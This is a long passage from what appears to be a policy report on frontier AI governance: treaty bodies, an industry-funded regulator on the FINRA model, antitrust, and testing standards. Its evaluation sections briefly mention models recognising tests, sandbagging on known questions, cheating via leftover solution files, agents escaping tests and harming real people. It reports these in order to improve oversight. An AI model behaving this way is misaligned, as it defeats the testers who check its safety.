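Neither the United States nor China signed the September statement. The day after the statement's launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reported. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had told the Security Council that Washington rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The administration has preferred a voluntary safety code, which Trump had American technology executives sign in September.

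The United States does not reject treaty bodies in general. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, runs ITU and won re-election in Doha with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). The United States also won seats on ITU's council and on the board that interprets the treaty rules for radio. American satellite companies need other countries to keep their frequencies clear, so their government gains from a common rule. A common rule on AI testing would mostly bind American labs, and the benefit to Washington is less obvious.

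China's stated position is friendlier to international bodies. In 2023 it backed talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and China's action plan of the same day included ITU among the bodies that should develop AI standards. The emphasis was on cooperation and sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries, which appeals to governments that feel shut out. But China did not offer to let foreign inspectors into its labs, so its support for state-led governance may not extend to letting other states examine its own companies.

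The US and Chinese governments have both rejected calls to slow AI development for the sake of safety, according to an Albanian report, Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. Still, on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, senior officials from the two countries pledged further talks on AI safety, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported. The IAEA is a hopeful precedent because Washington and Moscow supported it while they were enemies. But they shared an interest in keeping the bomb from others, and they could pursue it without opening their own arsenals to inspection.

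### Dubai, 2012

Some states have already tried to extend a treaty body's authority to a technology run largely by private organisations. In December 2012 ITU's members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone networks connect across borders. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the new version to give governments more authority over the internet, while the United States and many of its allies wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty.

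Delegates dropped the most far-reaching proposals. This left an article on network security, another on unsolicited bulk messages, and a separate non-binding resolution on the internet. Opponents feared that governments would use the article on messages as a pretext for inspecting and blocking content. ITU conferences normally decide by consensus, but near the end the delegations voted, 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions, to add a line about states' right of access to international networks. The United States, Britain and others then said they would not sign.

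Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new treaty, 89 (62%) did. It took effect in 2015 among the states that had accepted it, while the others stayed with the 1988 text. The new treaty did not bind the United States, home to most of the largest internet companies, and the internet continued to run much as before.

The dispute over the treaty has continued for 14 years since the conference. Two days before the Doha meeting opened, a group of African countries filed a proposal on the treaty's review process, even though an expert group had already finished a review, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other states wanted to end the process. The Internet Society opposed a new treaty conference because it might revive "the divisive 2012 split".

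A treaty body can therefore adopt a text that doesn't bind the states that matter most. Defenders of the treaty route can say that Dubai was an unusually bad case, because the delegates disagreed about whether governments should control the internet at all. By contrast, few governments want a model to help a terrorist group with a biological weapon. At the Security Council, Amodei suggested starting from that kind of agreement, with narrow bans that every country could support. But a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would still require somebody to decide which models are capable enough to worry about, so negotiators would again have to agree on thresholds.

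### Could the middle powers start without them?

Critics also say that treaties are too slow for this subject. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in 1953, and the agency opened in 1957. ITU's AI mandate predated ChatGPT until governments revised it at the Doha conference, and they won't meet to revise it again until 2030. Treaty design can avoid some of this delay. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the cuts for substances already on its list, and the change binds every party without new ratification. An AI treaty could fix the institution and its powers, and leave test procedures and numerical thresholds to a committee that meets often. Governments would need to trust that committee a good deal, because so much depends on the details of a test.

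A treaty body also starts with no models to test and few people who know how to test them. Supporters reply that the IAEA didn't own the world's reactors either, and got access from the governments that controlled them. This is a fair answer for labs whose home governments have joined, but access to the others still depends on Washington and Beijing.

Some governments propose to go ahead anyway. Stubb hopes the September statement will build enough momentum to draw in the bigger players. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. Macron's proposal resembles Trager's import rule, and it would give middle powers a means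 of influence besides persuasion.

As an invented example, suppose a lab expects a new model to earn $100 million in its first year, spread evenly, with $30 million of that from the coalition's countries. The coalition demands a month of outside testing before the model is released anywhere. Complying would cost the lab about $8 million (100 ÷ 12) and leaving those markets would cost $30 million, so it complies. If the coalition demanded a six-month delay, complying would cost $50 million and the lab would do better to leave. The break-even delay is 3.6 months. On these numbers, the coalition could use market access to secure outside testing and perhaps a short delay, but not a long ban.

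The lab's third choice is to release the model elsewhere at once and wait out the delay only in the coalition's countries, at a cost of $2.5 million a month. Customers in those countries would be without the model, while an attacker in another country could use it against them. Such a middle-power rule protects people better from a chatbot's bad advice than from a cyber attack launched abroad.

The coalition has other sources of leverage. The Netherlands, which signed the September statement, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, although a Dutch threat to withhold the machines would invite retaliation from Washington. Other useful members have hesitated, and Mesazhi noted that Japan, South Korea, India, France and Britain were all missing from the September list. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models from American labs,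 and a coalition without Britain would have to build that ability from scratch.

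## The case for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

Whoever writes the rules for frontier AI will need people who can test the models and enough computing power to do it properly. The labs already have both and could pay for more. Some of their leaders therefore propose a government-supervised regulator that the industry funds but no single lab controls. The United States has regulated stockbrokers in roughly this way since the 1930s, and now does so through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

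### How FINRA works

American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, a private nonprofit with more than 3,000 members. The firms fund it through fees based on their revenue, trading and staff numbers. FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines the firms' records and runs the exams that brokers must pass. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public.

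The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. Most new FINRA rules take effect only after the SEC has published them for comment and approved them, which can take up to 240 days. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. On FINRA's board, public governors must outnumber industry governors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

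In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, had brought the case. A private body that tried to block the release of an AI model on its own authority could run into the same problem.

### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating with no established procedure.

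On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for something more predictable. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asked the United States to set up a standards body that would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Weaker models are exempt.
2. Labs voluntarily share each new frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
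3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests have proved effective, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
5. The body updates the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter to start with, and replaces any that have become too easy. It consults the labs about them at first, but later writes its own "held-out" tests, which the labs never see.

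A lab that knows the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, or to refuse only those requests, without making it safer. Held-out tests make this much harder.

The plan keeps several features of FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority. Compulsory membership would come later, as a requirement to pass the body's tests. Hassabis did not explain who would approve the body's rules or hear an appeal from a lab whose model had failed. The Trump administration considered having the SEC supervise the body. The SEC knows a lot about conflicts of interest and fair procedure, but it would struggle to judge how much help with a virus a model should be allowed to give.

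Hassabis's plan also lacks a pass mark, though he described a threshold for deciding which models to test. The full 30 days would include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs. But 30 days is the maximum, so a lab that handed over its model four days before release would still be within the terms.

Raising the threshold for what counts as a frontier model could let dangerous models escape testing. Suppose the body decides in January that a model counts as frontier if it scores at least 60 on a hacking benchmark. A year later the best models score 85, and the body raises the threshold to 80. An open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) that now scores 70 would escape testing, although it is better at hacking than some models the body tested a year earlier. Defenders may have adapted to last year's models by then, though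 this is more plausible for software, where people can fix flaws, than for biology. The body could avoid the problem by adding a second threshold, based on danger, that doesn't rise when the best models improve. Hassabis has reason to want one, since he told Axios that open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei prefers something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that he wants a federal agency that can, from its first day, block a release, and that Sam Altman favours a US-led international forum.

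Hassabis also wants passing to become compulsory, so his plan and Amodei's could end up similar. They differ mainly in who makes the final decision and what happens until passing is compulsory. Under Hassabis's plan, a lab could decline to submit a worrying model during the voluntary stage. Even Anthropic, whose chief executive wants binding rules, chose in September not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI for testing before release, a first for a major model, as Fladgate reported.

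Hassabis gave no date for the change to compulsory testing and didn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

The American electricity industry's voluntary standards body became a regulator, but the change took nearly 40 years. After a large blackout in 1965, electricity companies formed a council that wrote voluntary standards for keeping the grid running. The standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress then passed a law in 2005 to make them enforceable, and the industry's body, now called NERC, has enforced them under a federal regulator since 2007.

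The main weakness of Amodei's plan is that it needs Congress at the start. Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits or testing before release, none of which had become law by late November 2026. A federal agency would also depend on the companies for expertise. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work, a practice investigators criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Still, the FAA had the legal power to ground the plane, and it did so for 20 months.

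### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The administration worked on a version of Hassabis's idea. Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation. The draft soon stalled, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August.

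*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the delay to public objections from Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true. 李 also reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

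On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three labs were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of 5 December 2026, neither the labs nor a major news outlet had announced a launch.

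李 lists the intended tasks:

- support for outside testing of models before release
- rules on how labs report safety and security incidents
- clear terms for carrying out the voluntary safety promises that labs have already made
- a system for certifying independent auditors

The last of these could be useful even to governments that dislike the rest. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028, so somebody will have to decide which auditors are competent.

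The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, does some of this, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up. The group had discussed possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and listed Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, as a possible scientific adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on its lists. Stan noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without them, and without a supervisor, SAFA would have FINRA's funding model but lack most of what makes FINRA's rules binding.

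Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside SAFA at first, although its standards might apply to them once their models were capable enough. Meta's absence would be a step back from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes advice on good practice and helps its members share information about threats. It doesn't certify auditors, as SAFA would, or judge models, as SAFA might. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new organisations, which may not solve the problem. SAFA could show that it was different by publishing a result that one of its founders disliked.

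### Money, expertise and speed

Good tests are expensive. When AISI raised its token limit for hacking tasks, it got a much better idea of what models could do, but each task could then use 20 times as much computing. A regulator would have to pay for such tests with every major release. Labs that spend billions of dollars on training could easily cover the cost, while a public agency would have to ask a legislature for the money.

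The same is true of salaries, and government hiring has other problems. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reported that the administration had dropped its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Many of the best evaluators have worked for a lab, so excluding former lab employees leaves few candidates. A private body could hire them and deal with conflicts of interest case by case.

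An industry body could also start work without a treaty or an act of Congress, but gaining a federal supervisor could slow its updates. Hassabis wants new tests perhaps every quarter, while the SEC can take 240 days to approve a FINRA rule. If the supervisor had to approve every change and took that long, two more updates could fall due before it decided on the first.

If the supervisor approved the thresholds and left the tests to the body, the body could still make a threshold easier to meet by changing a test, for example by allowing a second attempt per task. To catch such changes, the supervisor could ask the body to rerun older models on each new test, and step in only if a model's result changed from pass to fail or the reverse. This would be quicker than approving every change, though it might miss problems that arise only with newer models.

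### Labs judging themselves

FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to follow the rules properly. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises firms that work on securities lawsuits, so it is hardly neutral, but it is still surprising that FINRA didn't use its new power at all.

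Funders' influence could be a bigger problem in AI than in finance because there are so few labs. FINRA's members must keep paying to do business with the public, but labs could leave a voluntary body. If three labs split its cost equally and one left, it would lose a third of its budget. The staff would know this, so a lab could influence them without threatening to leave.

Hassabis's answer is an independent majority on the board and tests that the labs don't write. The independent majority helps less than it might seem, because nominally independent members can gradually acquire conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this "composition drift" and compares industry-funded evaluators with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated. Defenders can reply that even an imperfect shared body would be better than each lab judging itself, which is a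 good argument as long as the new body doesn't become a reason to delay a stronger one. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) makes a similar point from the history of finance, accepting self-regulatory organisations as one part of AI regulation but not as a replacement for public oversight.

Elon Musk has suggested that rival labs test one another's models. Competitors have a strong reason to look for faults, so leniency would be less of a worry, but they also have a reason to exaggerate the faults they find. Fladgate reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating such an agreement in September. It covers only models already on sale, which limits what each lab could learn about the other's plans, but the tests would come too late to affect a release.

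The comparison with FINRA is also weak on security, because FINRA's examinations don't produce information useful to an enemy. A body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and some of its findings might need to be secret. Hassabis would involve government agencies and the National Laboratories in the most sensitive tests. That is sensible, but the industry's body would still depend on the government for testing some of the gravest risks.

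### Smaller and open-weight developers

The big labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while a start-up would have to acquire them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

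Hassabis's plan deals with part of this by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers seats on the board. Frontier open-weight models are harder to accommodate. A closed model can pass with its safeguards on, because its owner controls how people use it. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so a careful tester would have to judge it without them, and it would fail more often.

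This may be the right result, because the open model is harder to control after release. But it would also suit the labs that sell closed models, and if those labs had written the test, nobody outside could be sure which reason had counted for more. A similar problem arose in 1980, when an American standards association was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipe exploited the association's open membership by recruiting 230 people to join and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

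The rules might also miss some of the developers they were meant for. A duty to pass evaluations before US deployment would be much harder to enforce against a foreign company that posts its model online for anyone to download than against one that sells access in the United States.

### The antitrust question

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually accept a joint technical standard if its benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but treat a plain agreement to produce less as illegal in itself. A shared definition of an "attempt" should therefore be safe. A threshold is riskier. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set one influences when its rivals' models can come out. A joint slowdown, which Hassabis thought his proposed body might have to coordinate, is the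 riskiest.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and that the heads of the other leading labs backed versions of his idea within hours. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, was "deeply suspicious". He warned that companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new regulation could appear to be "moat digging", or making it harder for rivals to catch up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

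Four consumers had by then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including one by Amodei that coordinating on pace would need a waiver.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the labs didn't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, since Lehane was talking about safety work and Amodei about the pace of development. But the companies have little official guidance on which joint work is legal. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors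 in December 2024 and, according to aicentral, had not replaced them by July 2026. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about serious threats, which would help with incident reports but not with thresholds.

Federal supervision could give an industry body much more protection from antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone links to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the Exchange's order. In 1975 the Court let the Exchange keep fixed commissions, which would normally count as price-fixing, because the SEC did have power over them. Similarly, if Congress gave a federal supervisor power over thresholds and slowdowns, an industry body could probably do things that would be illegal for three rivals acting alone.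 SAFA, as The Information described it, would have no such protection. Its reported plans for incident reporting and certifying auditors should be fairly safe, but a joint slowdown would not be.

The government may still provide a supervisor. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported. Its deadline is therefore 1 February 2027. Ferguson is one of its leaders, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

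## The case for government test institutes and technical committees first

Whoever supervises frontier AI will need tests that give the same result no matter who runs them. Some people therefore want to leave the argument over institutions for later and have those who already test models write down good practice first. They think a broad political body should either wait or limit itself to thresholds.

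Few people defend starting with government test institutes and technical committees as a complete plan, but it is close to what governments are doing. The main argument for it is that a rule means little until people agree how to measure what it limits. When AISI used a bigger token budget, its estimate of the length of hacking task that the best models could complete rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. If a legislature had banned the release of any model able to do eight-hour hacking tasks, those models would have been legal on the smaller budget and illegal on the larger one, so whoever chose the budget would have decided whether they could be released.

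Government testers also know things that a new body would have to learn. The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for involving such institutes more widely because they have technical staff, the standing of a public body, and working relations with one another. Governments that disagree about regulation can often still agree on how to document a test.

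### The Network and its guidance

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its founding mission statement (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

Members chose the present name in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on long-term priorities, while MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasises the removal of "safety". The new name suited the American government, which had already taken "safety" out of its own institute's name, and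 it described something that ten governments could agree on.

They then agreed fairly quickly. AISI published a first list of consensus areas and open questions in February 2026, and by late July the members had finished a full guidance document. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) marks the answers. The intended readers are third-party evaluators, many of them new to the work. The steps follow the order in which a tester would take them:

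1. Decide why to run the test and define exactly what it should measure, then check that the chosen benchmark measures it.
2. Write a protocol that covers the tasks, prompts, settings and scoring. Scoring has to be the same for every model, but prompts can differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do.
3. Elicit the model's abilities, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do.
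4. Run a small part of the test before the rest, and keep full logs along with the model's version, its settings and the state of its safeguards.
5. Read the transcripts for bugs and for cheating, such as a model finding the solutions in a file that somebody left in the test environment.

Some of this advice has a price. To stop testers from tuning their prompts on the same questions they report, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, that could leave 50. If the model solves 25 of them, the 95% margin of error is

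1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way. The model's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, which is not much use to someone applying a 50% threshold. Scoring all 200 tasks would halve the margin, but the tuning would have contaminated most of them. A bigger benchmark solves the problem, and the Network notes that very large ones don't need the same split, but good tasks are expensive to write.

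The guidance also does not cover designing new tests, studying how much a model helps a human user, or evaluating agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act over many steps. The models that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026 were working as agents. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will give agents particular attention next.

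Even within its scope, the guidance rarely sets a number. The two honest testers who got 40% and 64% from the same model could both have followed every step. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the number of attempts affects the score and asks testers to document their choice. The guidance is therefore mostly a reporting standard, with advice on procedure.

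The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been equally careful about its own role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with labs on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards".

### The formal standards bodies

ISO and IEC jointly run the best-established committee on AI standards. Its national delegations have equal votes, and governments can write its voluntary standards into law. It has published standards on terminology, guidance on risk management, and work on the robustness of neural networks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* gives several reasons not to expect much more from it soon. The committee responds to proposals from its members instead of setting its own agenda,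 its process is slow, and it typically revises a standard every five years. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, so a small evaluator may have to pay to read them.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five labs' safety frameworks with ISO and IEC standards on risk. The labs' frameworks name dangers and thresholds specific to frontier AI, but often don't explain why a threshold is where it is. The standards do require an organisation to justify its criteria and connect them to how likely and how severe a harm is, but they are abstract and were written with older kinds of AI in mind.

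Formal standard-setting can be slow even when a law depends on it. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards in support of the AI Act by April 2025. Adam Leon Smith attributed the delay to the complexity of the work, requirements with no existing international standard to copy, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

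In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one of these measures, a small group of already active experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee had been slow partly because so many people had a say, and it sped up by giving the drafting to fewer of them.

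Even that may not be enough. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting guidelines to use in the meantime. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must also review each standard before a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act. These standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so meeting the deadlines would still not have produced a European standard for testing frontier models.

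NIST has tried to help the committees by writing a "zero draft", a detailed first version that a standards body can take over and revise. NIST says people want AI standards quickly but also want a wider range of people to help write them, and it is hard for the draft to meet both demands. It published an outline for a testing standard on 29 July 2025, according to Akin's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). A year later the project's page still listed only an outline for that standard, although a companion document on how to describe models and datasets had reached a full public draft.

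The testing draft will offer a general framework but no specific methods. NIST's *Outline* puts the methods in an appendix, partly because of their "lack of maturity". The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST for separate guidance on general-purpose models, which could then go to the ISO/IEC committee. Its letter compares such a model with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The makers of the X-ray software know its inputs, possible outputs and important errors in advance, but nobody can list all the abilities of a general-purpose model that way.

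NIST has two more testing documents in draft. Comments on the benchmark guidance it issued in January 2026 closed at the end of March, but the Network was still citing the draft in July. The other document, which appeared in August, is a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). That method suits a hospital choosing software but would do little to make two labs' results comparable.

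### Is evaluation ready for standards?

The case for letting testers go first assumes that they will soon have reliable methods to write down. One reason to doubt this for some kinds of test is that benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, came out in November 2023, and by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates. Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, came out in August 2024, when the best model solved 17.5% of them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved close to 100%, with up to 30 attempts at each.

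Models can also score well because the questions, or very similar ones, were in their training data. Governments are responding with held-out tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported that NIST started a programme in July 2026 that runs models on blind datasets. In October, Scale AI unveiled DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI, the US government centre formerly called CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models generally got about 50% of the questions right and the best got about 67%. The test can therefore still measure improvement, though possibly not for long.

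Keeping a test's questions secret makes the test last longer but harder to check, because outsiders can't look for bad questions. A standards committee can't include secret questions in a published standard, so the standard has to describe how to write, protect and replace them.

The problem of models recognizing tests is harder to fix. The Network asks testers to report when a model remarks that it is being tested, but adds that a model may know this without saying so. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem, so more disclosure, the usual remedy, stops working.

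A uniform test procedure can make this worse, as the Volkswagen case showed. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to cut emissions while it lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars could recognise the test because it followed the same steps every time. The EU responded by adding tests on open roads, and the equivalent for AI would be checks on models in ordinary use. Unlike Volkswagen's software, a model may change its behaviour during a test without anyone at the lab intending it.

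Even an honest result may not carry over to other settings. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions differs from its accuracy on similar questions it hasn't seen, and the two have different margins of error. In February 2026, NIST illustrated a better way to calculate the uncertainty, using data from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, where the best models were already scoring close to the maximum.

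Averages can also hide inconsistency. An agent that always succeeds on 80 tasks and always fails on 20 gets the same score on average as one with an 80% chance of success on each of the 100, but only the first is predictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on the university's research on agents, which found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

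AISI ran into a conflict between realism and safety in its own work. It gave agents internet access during hacking tests because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Network recommends switching off internet access where it isn't essential. This is easy to follow for a science quiz, but for a realistic hacking test somebody still has to decide how much access is essential.

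A standard also has to specify whether it tests a model or the system a lab sells, meaning the model together with its safeguards, tools and surrounding software. The system can score very differently from the model alone. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers AISI's finding that better tools and software around a model consistently raise its scores on cyber tests. Safeguards lower scores, since they make a system refuse dangerous tasks that the model could do. The Frontier Model Forum wants separate test methods for each, and Singapore's institute has published advice on testing systems. A standard written for models could miss a danger that appears only when someone connects the model to good hacking tools.

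These problems affect some parts of a standard more than others. Keeping logs, stating the margin of error, recording the number of attempts and separating the questions used for tuning from those in the final test are good practice for almost any test, and will remain so when today's benchmarks are useless. Testers could standardise these practices now. They know much less about how to test agents, or how to find out what a model does when it detects no sign of being observed.

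### How the speeds compare

| Product | Time | Period counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | about 3 years | first proposal to publication | ISO's estimate |
| European AI Act standards (the later ones) | nearly 4 years | request in May 2023 to expected delivery in April 2027 | European Commission, CADE |
| ITU Recommendation | about 2 months | approval of a finished text only | ITU's estimate |
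| ICANN policy on new domain endings | about 5 years | start of the working group in 2016 to its final report in 2021 | ICANN's records |
| EU Code of Practice | just over 9 months | opening meeting to final text | European Commission |
| The Network's guidance | about 7 months | San Diego talks to publication | NIST, AI Security Institute |
| GPQA Diamond (benchmark) | about 10 months | release to a model outscoring experts | OpenAI's results for o1 |
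| Cybench (benchmark) | about 18 months | release to a near-perfect score | Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 |

If a committee had proposed an ISO standard naming Cybench on the day the benchmark came out, then at the usual pace it would have published the standard about 18 months after models had mastered the benchmark. Formal standards are too slow to specify which tests to run, so they have to stick to things that change slowly. The ITU figure looks much better than it is, because drafting a Recommendation often takes a year or more before the approval process starts.

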